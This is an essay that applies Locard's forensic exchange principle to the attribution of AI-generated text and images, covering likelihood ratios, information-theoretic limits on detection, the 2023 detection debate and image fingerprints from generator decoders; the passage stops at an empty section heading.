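# Locard's Exchange Principle and the Attribution of AI-Generated Content

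## What Locard's principle says and how it is carried over to AI output

According to Locard's exchange principle, one of the founding ideas of forensic science, people who commit a crime leave something of themselves at the scene and carry something of the scene away. An investigator who finds either can use it to connect the person to the place. The principle is named after Edmond Locard (1877–1966), a French physician who ran the police laboratory in Lyon, and most people know it as "every contact leaves a trace". Researchers who study generative AI, the systems that write text or make pictures on request, now make a similar claim. They argue that each model leaves marks in what it produces, and that an examiner who knows how to look can use those marks to identify the model.

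### Locard, Kirk and the slogan

Locard came to police work through medicine, as a pupil of Alexandre Lacassagne, the professor of forensic medicine at Lyon. Mazevet, Stagnara and Fischer (2007) write in *Le Dr Edmond Locard (1877-1966), le Sherlock Holmes lyonnais* that he opened his laboratory in the courthouse attic in January 1910, with two assistants, and paid for equipment himself. They write that the laboratory could prove whether someone had been at the scene of a crime, but that the police and the courts had to decide guilt. That June, Locard matched the thumbprints of two suspects to prints on a flower vase from a robbery. According to Sander (2025), in *Spekulative Forensik*, he boasted that the case led to the first conviction in a French court on physical evidence alone.

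Locard set out the idea behind the principle in his 1920 book *L'enquête criminelle et les méthodes scientifiques*. *The Sydney Declaration* (Roux, Bucht and colleagues, 2022), a statement of principles by a group of forensic scientists, translates the passage as saying that nobody can act with the intensity that crime requires without "leaving multiple signs of his passage". Locard adds that the criminal sometimes leaves these signs at the scene and sometimes takes them away on his body or clothes. Another translation, in *Trace Evidence Overview for Attorneys* (Houck, 2011), has "traces" in place of "signs". Locard opened the chapter on traces in a 1923 police manual with nearly the same sentence, but kept only the half about what the criminal leaves behind.

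Both sentences concern a criminal under strain, not contact in general. *Fractured Patterns*, a column from the microscopy firm McCrone Associates, reports that Duayne Dillon did not find the term "Exchange Principle" in Locard's publications. The earliest recorded use is in a 1940 book by Reginald Morrish. The slogan about every contact is also a summary by other people, though scientists still credit it to Locard. *Qualitative and semi‐quantitative primary and secondary transfer of metal traces*, a 2026 study of metal particles on hands, opens with the slogan as a statement of his principle.

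Roux and colleagues think that shortening the principle to a slogan did harm. The slogan leaves out what kind of activity produced the trace, and it goes from cause to effect, while an investigator has to reason from an effect back to its possible causes. Locard knew that investigators had to reason backward. Sander quotes him as calling the observation of traces stillborn unless conjecture orders and explains it, but objects that he let imagination fill many gaps in the evidence.

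The American criminalist Paul Kirk took the opposite view in his 1953 textbook *Crime Investigation*. Kirk lists what an offender leaves unintentionally, from hair and clothing fibres to scratched paint and blood, and calls these traces a silent witness. In the wording that McCrone Associates reprint, such evidence "cannot be wholly absent", and "Only its interpretation can err". (The Open University's free course page *Pioneers of forensic science* gives the second phrase as "Only in its interpretation can there be error".) On Kirk's view, the trace is always there, and if nobody finds it, the searchers are at fault. Applied to AI, this would mean that every generated sentence identifies its model, and that an examiner who cannot name the model has not looked hard enough.

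Locard's own manual gives little support for anything so strong. A metal blade has notches in its edge from sharpening and use, and these scratch the wood when a burglar forces a drawer with it. In *An Exchange in Locard's Own Words (Part 2)*, a translation from the 1939 edition, Locard tells the examiner to run a suspect's tool over wood of the same hardness, or over paraffin or pewter, and compare the scratches with those on the drawer. The drawer, whose marks are of unknown origin, is called the questioned item, and the test scratches, whose origin is known, are reference samples. Locard rates the comparison highly only if the tool has had little or no use since the burglary. Otherwise the notches have changed, and the examiner can compare only the dimensions of the blade, which Locard calls "very weak evidence".

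The width of a chisel's blade is a class characteristic, a feature that a whole group of sources shares. The pattern of notches in the blade is an individual characteristic, one that only a single source produces as far as anyone knows. That qualification is needed because nobody has examined every chisel. Kirk claimed that physical evidence cannot be wrong, but Locard had already worked out in 1907 how to counterfeit a fingerprint with a rubbery mould.

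### From a match to an inference of contact

Inman and Rudin (2002), in *The origin of evidence*, set out the steps between a broken object and a conclusion about a crime. Forensic scientists had traditionally started with transfer. Inman and Rudin added an earlier step, the division of matter, because matter has to divide before any of it can move.

An object divides when enough force acts on it. Each piece keeps properties of the whole, such as colour and chemical composition, and gains new ones at the break, like the torn edge of a sheet of paper that fits the other half. Some of these features point to one object, while others are shared by everything made in a similar way. Some change or disappear as the pieces scatter and age. The size of a piece also affects how far it narrows the search for its source. A large shard of patterned pottery still shows the pattern, which narrows the search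 to the makers who used it, but a grain from the same pot shows only minerals found in many makers' pots.

Then comes transfer, the movement of the piece from one thing to another. Division and transfer go on whether or not anyone notices. The rest of the scheme consists of things that people do:

- Identification answers the question of what the item is. Sometimes the inquiry can stop there, since a court trying someone for possession of marijuana does not usually need to know which field it grew in.
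- Classification places the item in a group, and may lead on to individualization, the conclusion that the questioned item and the reference sample share one origin.
- Association is the inference that the source of the transferred material and the thing it turned up on were in contact.
- Reconstruction puts such contacts in order in space and time. It can address where, how and when. Physical evidence, Inman and Rudin write, can never answer why.

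In their example, an examiner finds a carpet fibre on a dead body and compares it with fibres from the carpet of a van. The fibres are of the same type and their dyes are indistinguishable, as one would expect if the fibre had moved from the van to the body during the crime and stayed there until somebody collected it. But this shows only that the fibres match. The examiner still has to consider every other carpet or product made from such fibres, and estimate how probable it would be to find this fibre on the body if it had come from one of those. Only comparing the two explanations can support the inference that the body and the van's carpet were in contact.

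Forensic scientists express that comparison as a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)

Here E is the evidence, H₁ is one account of its origin and H₂ is another; P(E | H₁) means "the probability of E if H₁ is true". The ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under the first account than under the second. A ratio of 1 means the evidence fits both accounts equally well and does not help choose between them. If the ratio is 100, the evidence is a hundred times more probable if the fibre came from the van than if it came from elsewhere. The probability that the fibre came from the van also depends on what else the investigators know, so a ratio of 100 does not make the van a hundred times more probable than elsewhere as the source.

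Houck points out that a "common source" may mean a manufacturer, a factory, a production batch or a single worn and damaged object, depending on the evidence, and that a method that can identify only the broader levels may still give the best answer available. For AI output, the corresponding levels would be something like the developer, the model family, the particular version, and a copy that someone has trained further.

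### Closer to a shoe print than to a fibre

Inman and Rudin noticed that their new first step does not apply to every kind of transfer. An examiner studies a shoe print or a fingerprint for its pattern. A finger may also leave sweat and a few cells, and a laboratory could test the cells for DNA, but no part of the finger had to break off to leave the pattern of its ridges. They conclude that matter must divide before it transfers, whereas "the transfer of traits may not" require division. They are somewhat tentative about this distinction, and a footnote records a suggestion that the two kinds of transfer are ends of one continuum.

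A language model is, physically, a large file of numbers. When a computer uses it to produce a paragraph, none of those numbers goes into the paragraph, so an examiner has no material from the model to weigh or put under a microscope. But the paragraph can have a pattern that would have been different had another model produced it. For AI output, a trace is therefore any feature that is there because of the model that produced the output, and the source is the model or person that produced the item under examination.

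A shoe print also shows how class characteristics might differ from individual ones. A new sole leaves the tread design common to every shoe from the same mould, and only wear and chips set one shoe apart. Copies of a model do not wear, so a thousand servers running the same file will produce outputs with the same patterns. Those patterns can at best identify the model, and hardly ever the machine that ran it.

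The analogy has two limits. A sole has a fixed shape, and each print reproduces some of it, but a model's output involves chance. The same request will often produce different answers, so the trace has to be a tendency. There is also no real exchange, because producing a text does not change the model. Locard's 1920 passage also describes what the criminal carries away, which has no counterpart in the model, although the company that runs it may keep a log of the request.

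### Where a model's habits can enter

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, the program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and starts again. If token i has score zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

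where T, the temperature, is a setting that whoever runs the model can choose. At a temperature of 1 a token whose score is higher than another's by 1 is about 2.7 times as probable. At 0.5 it is about 7.4 times as probable, so that the program draws the leading candidates more often and the text varies less.

Habits, meaning lasting differences in probabilities, can enter at several points in this loop. The scores depend on the text the developer trained the model on and on later rounds of training that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. The temperature and any standing instructions the provider adds out of the user's sight also affect the output. If one model begins 3 per cent of its sentences with "However" and another 1 per cent, that difference is almost useless to an examiner who has a single sentence but quite informative over a thousand.

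Some habits are easy to see, such as the longer answers, more headings and recurring ways of opening a reply that Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) mention in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*. Others show up only in counts. *Your Large Language Models are Leaving Fingerprints* reports slight differences in how often models use certain words and grammatical forms. It also reports that models in one family tend to share these patterns, which makes them class characteristics by the definitions above. For example, the pattern of a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the file) resembled that of the 65-billion-parameter version.

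Image generators differ in design. A generative adversarial network (GAN) turns a short list of random numbers into a picture. Its developers train it against a second network that learns to distinguish its pictures from real ones. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it gradually over many steps, usually guided by the user's description. Many diffusion models do this on a compressed version of the picture, which another network then expands into pixels.

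Up-sampling, the enlargement of a small grid of values into a bigger one, is one source of traces in generated images. Al Sannat, in *A Conservation-of-Trace Framework for Authenticating Imagery in the Age of Generative AI*, a guest post on the website of a forensic software company, explains that generators build a picture by repeating this step. The network fills in the new values by the same learned rule across the grid, which can leave a faint regular texture. The texture is mostly invisible to the eye, but frequency analysis reveals it by breaking the picture down into repeating patterns of different spacing. Al Sannat adds that the artefacts of GANs are consistent across architectures because they come from up-sampling operations that the whole class uses. They are therefore useful for deciding whether a GAN made a picture, but much less useful for identifying which GAN.

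### Who applies the principle to digital material

Teachers of digital forensics were citing Locard before generative AI became an issue. *Digital evidence*, a teaching module from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), presents the exchange principle as a foundation of the subject, with the data people leave on devices and networks replacing fibres and mud. The Open University's course material is more cautious, describing the principle as one about physical evidence and warning that "touch" and "contact" may need reinterpreting for computers.

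Both distinguish between a trace and a person. UNODC's example is a racist message posted from a Twitter account. The data can show directly that somebody used the account to post it. Concluding that the account's owner posted it is a further inference that needs more evidence, just as the use of a password does not prove who typed it. Attributing AI output to a person takes one more step, because even a perfect identification of the model does not establish who asked it for the text, or why.

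In *Challenges and Perspectives of the Digital Trace*, Zachar Kuchtová and Meteňko use the term "synthetic traces" for material from generative models that has the form of evidence, including a timestamp and metadata, but no confirmed causal link to a real event. Hybrid traces combine real and synthetic material, such as real audio with artificial pictures, and pseudo-traces are deliberate fakes. They argue that investigators, who used to ask what a trace reveals, must now first ask whether it is real.

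Their worry is about traces of events, which differ from traces of models. A generated video of a burglary may be a good trace of the generator even though it is not a trace of any burglary. Zachar Kuchtová and Meteňko touch on this when they call for "algorithmic attribution", the study of where a data object came from and how the system behind it behaved, but they do not explain how an examiner would do it.

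AI researchers have discussed the idea at length. *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, whose title closely echoes Locard's slogan, states the claim most plainly for text. *Who Generated This 3D Asset?* (2026) treats it as established that generative models leave identifiable traces in images and 3D assets. Forensic linguists have long attributed disputed texts to people by idiolect, a person's individual habits of language. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes systems that can imitate a wide range of styles as the most serious challenge yet to that framework.

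A fingerprint is a trace that a model leaves without anyone intending it. A watermark is a hidden signal that a provider adds deliberately and can later test for, usually with a secret key. Detection means deciding whether a person or an AI made an item, and attribution means deciding which model made it. An examiner first recovers the trace from the questioned item, then measures how well it agrees with reference samples. Attribution is closed-set when the true source is known to be among the candidates and open-set when it may not be. Modarres and colleagues note that most earlier work on text was closed-set.

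### Three claims in one sentence

"Every model leaves a trace" combines three claims: that a trace exists, that it survives, and that it identifies a single model. Each can be true even when the next is false. Roux and colleagues divide the physical case into more conditions. A trace must form, transfer and persist; someone must notice, recover and compare it; and the examiner must know how common such traces are in the surroundings. They write that all of this is critical and most of it is outside anyone's control.

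The most modest claim is that a model leaves traces in its output, and researchers can test this in the laboratory with outputs of known origin. If a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, can distinguish two models' answers to the same questions much better than chance, something in the answers depends on the model.

Survival concerns whether a fingerprint remains detectable after people shorten or rewrite a text or resize a picture. Modarres and colleagues separate the question of whether a fingerprint exists from the conditions under which it can still be detected. Work on touch DNA shows that a later contact can largely mask an earlier one. In *Forensic trace DNA analysis to answer activity-level questions*, a 2026 study based on an American murder case, researchers had people transfer DNA by way of a knife sheath. When the transfer was indirect, four of five profiles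 from the sheath's snap came mostly from the last person to handle it. The first of six theories the researchers draw from their results is "Every Contact Establishes a New Equilibrium".

A trace can also reach an item through an intermediary, without direct contact between the item and the trace's source. This is called secondary transfer. In the simple case described in the study of metal particles, someone touches a metal object and then leaves particles of it on another surface. The study also cites an experiment in which an ultraviolet powder passed along a chain of as many as four transfers. With AI, the intermediary may be a second model that its developer trained on the first model's output.

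Singling out is the hardest of the three because it depends on all the sources the examiner has not looked at, as with the carpet fibre. A closed-set test hides this problem, since a program that must choose among eight models will pick one of them even if a ninth model or a person wrote the text. One measure of the risk is the false positive rate, which is the share of items lacking the tested property that the test still flags. For an AI-text detector, that is the share of human texts it flags.

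How much of this an examiner needs to establish depends on the provenance claim, the statement they make about an item's origin to someone who will act on it. To claim "This model wrote the letter", the examiner needs to show that all three claims hold for that letter. A class characteristic can be enough to support "A model of this family probably wrote it", provided the examiner knows how often people and other models produce the same characteristic.

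## When an output can carry a trace of its model

Before comparing a questioned text with anything, an examiner has to determine whether the text could identify its source at all. A model's fingerprint is a tendency, and a text can be too short or too constrained for that tendency to show. Using probability theory, one can calculate how much an ideal examiner, who knew every candidate model's exact probabilities, could learn from the text. Real examiners do worse, so if the ideal examiner would fail, the comparison is not worth making.

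Suppose two candidate models received the same request. Each has some probability of returning any given text. Call the two sets of probabilities, or distributions, P and Q.

### Evidence adds up token by token

Because a language model draws one token at a time, the probability of a whole text x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The likelihood ratio P(x) / Q(x) is then a product too, and taking logarithms turns it into a sum:

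log [P(x) / Q(x)] = Σₜ log [P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) / Q(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)]

Here xₜ is the token at position t. A token adds to the total if it was more probable under P, subtracts from it if it was more probable under Q, and leaves it unchanged if it was equally probable under both. With natural logarithms, the unit of evidence is the nat, so a likelihood ratio of 100 is about 4.6 nats.

To find how much evidence to expect when P really is the source, take the average over all the texts P might produce:

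D(P‖Q) = Σₓ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from P to Q. It is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) lists, as a standard fact, a chain rule that splits the divergence by position. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) shows that the divergence between two language models' texts is the sum, over all positions, of the divergence between their next-token probabilities, averaged over the openings that P tends to write.

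We can therefore measure evidence per token. A likelihood ratio of 100 is about 4.6 nats of evidence, so if each token contributes 0.01 nats on average, reaching it takes about 4.6 / 0.01 = 460 tokens, or roughly 350 English words.

That is only an average. If each token contributes little and the contributions are roughly independent, the total after 460 tokens follows a bell curve with a mean of 4.6 and a standard deviation of about 3. About half of such texts will have a ratio below 100, and about 6 in 100 will favour the wrong model.

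Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, measured how far apart real models are. They estimated the divergences, in bits per byte, from the probabilities each model gave to 10,000 passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text. (A byte is about one letter, and a bit is 0.69 nats.) Copies of one small model trained from different random starting points were around 0.1 apart. The median was 0.40 between a model and a further-trained (fine-tuned) version of it, and 2.2 between models paired at random across all types.

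At about four bytes per token, even 0.1 bits per byte is nearly 0.3 nats per token, and an ideal examiner would reach a ratio of 100 in under 20 tokens. So 0.01 nats is a pessimistic figure for an examiner who knows the request and can compute both models' probabilities. It may not be pessimistic for one who has neither the request nor those probabilities and must estimate the models' tendencies from reference samples.

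Storing a model's weights at 8-bit precision, a common way to save memory, moved the model a median of 0.44 bits per byte from the original. A compressed copy can therefore be about as far from the original as a fine-tuned one, which complicates collecting such samples.

Some parts of a text also carry more evidence of its model than others. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared small models whose training differed only in its random elements. By the end of training, the models agreed closely on highly predictable tokens, and they agreed more on function words such as "the" and "of" than on nouns, verbs and adjectives. They disagreed more on rare tokens than they had before training began. This suggests that an examiner learns most from the places where the model had a real choice of words.

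### Texts that reveal almost nothing

Some prompts leave hardly any choice of answer. Suppose two models, P and Q, are asked for the capital of France. P answers "Paris" 99 times in 100 and Q 98 times, and both answer "Lyon" the rest of the time. "Paris" has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 / 0.98, or about 1.01, in favour of P. "Lyon" favours Q by two to one, but it is so rare that the average evidence per answer is only about 0.003 nats. A better technique would not help, because both models nearly always produce the same word.

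The same applies to longer passages, such as copied quotations. Once a model has started on a famous speech, each next word is nearly certain for any model that can reproduce the speech accurately, so the quoted words give almost no evidence of which of those models produced them. If a 600-token letter contains a 500-token quotation, only the other 100 tokens count as evidence. At 0.01 nats each, they give a likelihood ratio of 2.7.

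A fixed format, such as a date, a form letter or a list of required headings, is less restrictive but still leaves little choice. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, gives the example of a 500-word summary of a set article. The task reduces the variety among students' answers and limits what an AI can write, so student and AI answers overlap more than they would in a personal reflection.

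The unknown prompt is a worse problem. So far both models have received the same known request, but an examiner with a questioned letter does not usually have the request. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, notes that a model's output also depends on its version, its standing instructions, its sampling settings, and any later translation or revision. The probability of a text under P is therefore an average over everything the user might have asked for:

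P(x) = Σ꜀ w(c) P(x | c)

Here c is a possible prompt and w(c) is the probability that the user typed it. If P produces a certain short reply in 1 of 1,000 conversations without being given the text, and Q does so in 1 of 100,000, the ratio of the two probabilities is 100. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that the user dictated the reply and asked the model to repeat it, which either model would do, the reply's probability becomes about 0.002 under P and 0.001 under Q, and the ratio drops to about 2.

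A known prompt can help a great deal. At a temperature near zero, the program almost always picks the highest-scoring token, so an examiner with the right file, prompt and settings could rerun the request. In principle, a single token that the candidate could not have produced rules it out. The KL divergence is then infinite, because P gives some probability to a text that is impossible under Q. In practice, the examiner would have to be sure that all the settings were correct and that nobody had edited the text.

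### The limit on any test

KL divergence gives the average evidence. A second measure, total variation distance, gives the limit on what any test can achieve with one output:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σₓ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The total variation distance between two text distributions, P and Q, is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no text in common. It is also the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of texts. It therefore limits how well any test can distinguish P from Q, because every test amounts to choosing a set of texts to attribute to P and attributing the rest to Q. The same definition applies to pictures.

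Schnell derives the lowest possible error rate for the case where both sources are equally probable beforehand. The best rule is always to name the source under which the text is more probable. For any text x this rule goes wrong only when the other source produced it, which contributes ½ min{P(x), Q(x)} to the error. Adding this up over all texts gives

lowest error = ½ [1 − TV(P, Q)]

The total variation distance between the two models asked about France is 0.01, so an ideal examiner names the wrong model 49.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The examiner could avoid all errors only if the distance were 1, meaning that no text could come from both models.

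Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(D/2) with D in nats, connects the two measures. Ten tokens at 0.01 nats each give D = 0.1 and a distance of at most 0.22, so even the best test is wrong at least 39 per cent of the time. At 50 tokens, the minimum error rate is 25 per cent. From 200 tokens on, the inequality gives no useful limit, since the distance can never exceed 1. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves a version for a test that examines only k tokens of a longer text. The test's advantage over guessing grows at most with the square root of k.

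If someone edits a text by a rule that does not depend on which model wrote it, such as deleting every second sentence, the KL divergence can fall but cannot rise. Such editing therefore never adds evidence about the source, but experiments are needed to find out how much it removes in practice.

### The 2023 exchange over detection

These limits became the subject of a dispute in 2023, when two groups at the University of Maryland applied them to the detection of AI text. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, expressed the limit through the AUROC. This is the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen AI text than to a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They proved that for any detector

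AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

With a distance of 0.2, the best possible AUROC is 0.68. If false alarms must be rare, the distance has to be larger: a detector that catches 90 per cent of AI texts while flagging only 1 per cent of human ones needs a distance of at least 0.89. The theorem holds for any two distributions, so it also applies to telling one model from another.

Sadasivan and colleagues also argued that detection would get harder, assuming that better models come closer to human writing. Their evidence for this assumption was thin. In one experiment, they trained small networks on an artificial language and found that the larger ones came closer to it. In another, they compared web text with the output of GPT-2 models of four sizes, after sorting the vocabulary into five groups and replacing each token with its group. The estimated distance fell as the models grew. But merging tokens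 can only hide differences, so they estimated a lower bound on the real distance, which can fall even if the distance itself does not. GPT-2 was also trained only to predict text. Later assistants are trained further towards a preferred style, and there is no obvious reason why that should bring them closer to how people write.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accepted the bound and objected to the conclusion. An investigator who suspects that a Twitter account is a bot can read hundreds of its posts. With n independent samples from one source, the relevant distance is between the distributions of whole collections, and it approaches 1 as n grows:

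TVₙ = 1 − exp(−n I + o(n))

The Chernoff information, I, is positive whenever the two distributions differ, and o(n) stands for terms that become negligible relative to n as n grows. If the distance for a single text is δ, the number of texts needed grows roughly as 1/δ². A distance of 0.1 limits the AUROC to about 0.6 for one text, but a hundred texts, up to a constant factor, would make detection feasible. Even the question about France would eventually separate the two models, though at 0.003 nats per answer it would take nearly 1,500 answers to reach an average likelihood ratio of 100.

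Both sides were right about the case they analysed. Sadasivan and colleagues considered what happens as the distributions of human and machine text move closer together while the amount of evidence stays fixed. Chakraborty and colleagues instead added evidence without changing the distributions. Their result assumes that the samples are independent and all come from the same source. The second assumption fails if a person and a program share the account. They also extended their theorem to sentences that depend on each other, as sentences on one topic do, and found that detection then requires more of them. In their tests on news articles and encyclopedia paragraphs, detectors did better on longer passages, which agrees with the theory.

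Later work has mostly accepted both results and addressed what they leave out. Schnell points out that a longer text cannot make the best possible test worse, but that without further assumptions the error is not guaranteed to shrink towards zero, since the extra text might be boilerplate.

Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, give a formula for the shortest usable text, for detectors that average a score over tokens:

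n* = (1/ρ) × [(z₁₋α σ₀ + z₁₋β σ₁) / (μ₁ − μ₀)]²

The μs and σs are the means and standard deviations of the per-token score for the two sources, and ρ corrects for dependence between tokens. The z values come from the bell curve and depend on the false positive rate α and the miss rate β that the user will accept. The number of tokens needed grows with the inverse square of the separation μ₁ − μ₀, so halving the separation quadruples it. If the score is the log-likelihood ratio from the 0.01-nat example and the tokens are independent, a false positive rate of 1 per cent and a miss rate of 20 per cent require about 500 tokens. Janga and Zhan recommend that a detector return no verdict at text lengths where it catches too little.

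Garland dropped the assumption that the examiner knows both distributions. A university knows roughly how an AI writes but not how a particular student does. If it wants to protect every student, the student whose writing is closest to the AI's sets the limit. The share of AI texts a detector catches cannot exceed the permitted false positive rate plus the distance between that student and the AI. With a 1 per cent false positive rate and a distance of 0.05, the detector can catch at most 6 per cent of AI texts. Garland stresses that these figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the distances. But the same reasoning applies to attribution between models. When an examiner tries to attribute a text to one model and no other, the most similar rival model sets the limit, even if the examiner has never heard of it.

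### Four regimes, and a language with one letter

A more pessimistic claim comes from Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle (2024), in *Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?*. They conclude that, in realistic settings, attribution to a specific model can be impossible even with unlimited data. Their framework is identification in the limit, which E. M. Gold introduced in 1967 to study how anyone could learn a language from examples alone. The examiner sees an endless list of texts, which includes every text the source can produce at least once, in any order. The examiner succeeds by eventually settling on the right source and never changing that answer again. Cebrian and colleagues distinguish four cases:

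| Candidate models | How the theory treats an output | Can the examiner identify the source? |
|---|---|---|
| Infinitely many | Possible or impossible | No |
| Infinitely many | More or less probable | No |
| Finitely many | Possible or impossible | Yes |
| Finitely many | More or less probable | Not always |

In a language with one letter, x, there could be infinitely many candidates. One can produce strings of any length, and the others can produce strings of up to 1 letter, up to 2, and so on. However long the strings on the list get, some candidate with a limit still fits, so the examiner can never be sure that there is no limit. This problem doesn't arise with finitely many candidates. If the source can produce all of a narrower candidate's texts and others besides, the list will eventually include a text that the narrower candidate cannot produce.

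Neither case is much like a real language model. The formula that turns a model's scores into probabilities gives every token some chance of being drawn. Unless the provider cuts off the improbable tokens, models with the same vocabulary can therefore produce the same set of texts and differ only in how often they produce each one. Such models belong in the last row of the table, the case for which Cebrian and colleagues offer a new result.

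Their proof uses two sources that both produce strings of x of every length. The first source produces the string of n letters with probability 3/4 × 1/2ⁿ when n is odd and 3/2 × 1/2ⁿ when n is even. For the second source, the factors are 5/4 for odd lengths and 1/2 for even lengths. An adversary arranges the list by length, as x, xx, xxx and so on. The list is the same for both sources, so nobody can tell from it which source is the true one.

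The proof is correct, but it depends on hiding the frequencies. Strings of even length make up half of the first source's output and one sixth of the second's, so an examiner who receives random outputs can tell the sources apart by counting even and odd strings. Each even string multiplies the likelihood ratio by 3 in favour of the first source, and each odd string multiplies it by 0.6. If the first source is the true one, the log of the ratio rises by an average of 0.29 nats per string, which corresponds to a ratio of more than 100 after 16 strings.

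Chakraborty and colleagues show that any two different distributions can eventually be told apart from independent samples. Cebrian and colleagues concede that random samples would reveal the difference over time, yet they conclude that two models whose outputs overlap everywhere are indistinguishable in principle. This does not follow from their setting, which is an endless list in an order chosen by an opponent. They describe it as the most favourable setting for defenders, but it is not favourable when the opponent controls the order.

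The adversary is still partly realistic, because someone running a disinformation campaign chooses which outputs to publish. In the toy language, a person with the first source could discard four out of every five even strings, and what remained would match the second source exactly. The proof therefore supports a warning about selected samples.

Cebrian and colleagues also tried to count the candidate models. Using a Stanford catalogue of 359 language models and 112 datasets, they calculated how many versions could exist if people fine-tuned each open model on at most one dataset. The number passed 30,000 by 2025, doubling about every half year. With up to three datasets per model, it approached ten million. These are possible combinations, most of which nobody has built.

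As the number of rival models grows, the amount of text needed to identify the true one rises only logarithmically. Suppose that each of 30,000 rivals is as probable beforehand as the true model and differs from it by 0.01 nats per token. It then takes about 1,500 tokens to make the true model a hundred times more probable than all the rivals combined, compared with 460 tokens for a single rival. Each doubling of the number of rivals adds only about 70 tokens. New fine-tuned versions pose a greater difficulty because they may be very close to existing models, and the evidence per token against the nearest rival would then keep shrinking.

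Computing power is a smaller obstacle than they suggest, at least for one document. By their own optimistic estimate, the Frontier supercomputer could check a text of 100,000 tokens against every catalogued model in 1.3 seconds. Checking everything that Americans generate in a year would take it about 200 years, but an examiner with one questioned letter need not do that. The examiner does need access to the models, however, and many companies do not release their models' probabilities.

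### Testing a whole set of outputs

*Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (Canonne, Pote and Sarkar, 2025) starts from random samples instead of an adversary's list. It draws on distribution testing, which studies how many samples are needed to decide whether an unknown distribution is close to a known one or far from it. The paper's program, Anubis, takes a set of outputs and one suspect model and tests whether most of the outputs came from that model. It needs no description of any rival model, so it is useful when the true source may not be on any list.

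Anubis first draws fresh outputs from the suspect model. It then sorts these and the questioned outputs into buckets by each output's probability under that model, with each bucket covering a factor of two. If the two sets fill the buckets in different proportions, Anubis rejects the suspect model. If the proportions agree, it compares how often individual outputs recur within each bucket, since the sets could still differ there.

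In theory, this takes too many samples to be practical. Even if the program only has to recognise an exact match with the suspect model, the proven bound on the number of samples grows with the square root of the number of possible outputs. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token outputs, and the square root of that is 50,000.

Experiments needed far fewer samples. Canonne and colleagues had three small code-writing models each produce 2,000 solutions to each of 164 short programming problems. With about 2,000 samples, Anubis reached an AUROC of 0.9 or more, as long as it only had to tell sets written very largely by the suspect model apart from sets containing little of its work. With 1,000 samples, it was still at least 80 per cent reliable.

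The program needs a thousand or more answers to one known question, as well as the suspect model's probabilities. Those probabilities are not straightforward to get, because different sequences of tokens can spell the same text. GPT-2 can produce "a!=b" in at least two ways, for example, and the probability of the text is the sum of the probabilities of all the sequences that spell it. A company auditing its own code might meet these conditions, but someone with a single anonymous letter has only one sample, which is too few for distribution testing.

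### Whether every output can carry a trace

If P and Q differ, some texts must be more probable under P and others under Q, because both sets of probabilities add up to one. But a text can also be equally probable under both, which makes the likelihood ratio 1. The slogan is therefore false if it means that every output must provide evidence of which model produced it.

Exact ties are probably rare, so nearly every output shifts the odds by some amount, but this does little to defend Locard's principle here. "Paris" shifted the odds by 1 per cent, and any error in estimating the two models' probabilities would outweigh that. The shift also depends on which rival model the examiner considers. A paragraph that favours P over Q by 100 to 1 may be useless for telling P from a fine-tuned copy of P.

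Any two models that respond differently to known requests can be told apart, given enough independent responses, but the same claim can't be defended for every single output. Although Kirk blamed the searchers for any missing trace, a one-word answer or a copied quotation may contain no trace to find. An examiner is right to report that such an item cannot be attributed.

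## Recovering and comparing traces in images

A short letter may have only a few dozen places where the model could plausibly have produced a different word. But a colour picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels contains more than three million numbers, so even a very faint tendency can show up. Nobody can calculate the probability of a whole picture under every candidate generator, so examiners look for a weak pattern that recurs in one generator's pictures whatever they depict.

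### Where the pattern comes from

Part of the pattern comes from up-sampling, the step in which a generator enlarges a picture. *EviDet* (2026) notes that both GANs and diffusion models leave such traces, but that a detector built around one fixed form of the texture performs worse when developers change the enlargement method or process the picture more heavily afterwards. Noise also affects the pattern. *INSIGHT* (2025), summarising earlier work, mentions the random values that GANs inject while building a picture. Some diffusion models work on a compressed picture, and *Order within Chaos* (2026) argues from a simplified mathematical model that compressing and re-expanding a picture weakens the fine pixel-to-pixel noise that a camera would have recorded.

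The decoder is the network that expands the compressed picture into pixels. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the pattern depends on the decoder in *Fingerprints Run in the Family*. They took compressed pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used open generator, and expanded them with the decoder from version 2.1. Their attribution program assigned all 24 sets of test pictures to version 2.1. When they made the opposite swap, only 1 of 24 sets kept its original attribution.

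The decoder is only part of the explanation. Chen and colleagues also passed finished pictures through the encoder and decoder of a different family. Pictures from three newer families (SDXL, FLUX.1 and SD3.5) were still attributed to their original family in at least 19 of 24 sets, while those from the two older versions of Stable Diffusion were in only 3 sets and 1 set, respectively. The generator Playground v2 shares SDXL's architecture, encoder and decoder, but its developers trained it from scratch. Its fingerprint was about as far from SDXL's as from those of the older families.

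### The procedure for cameras

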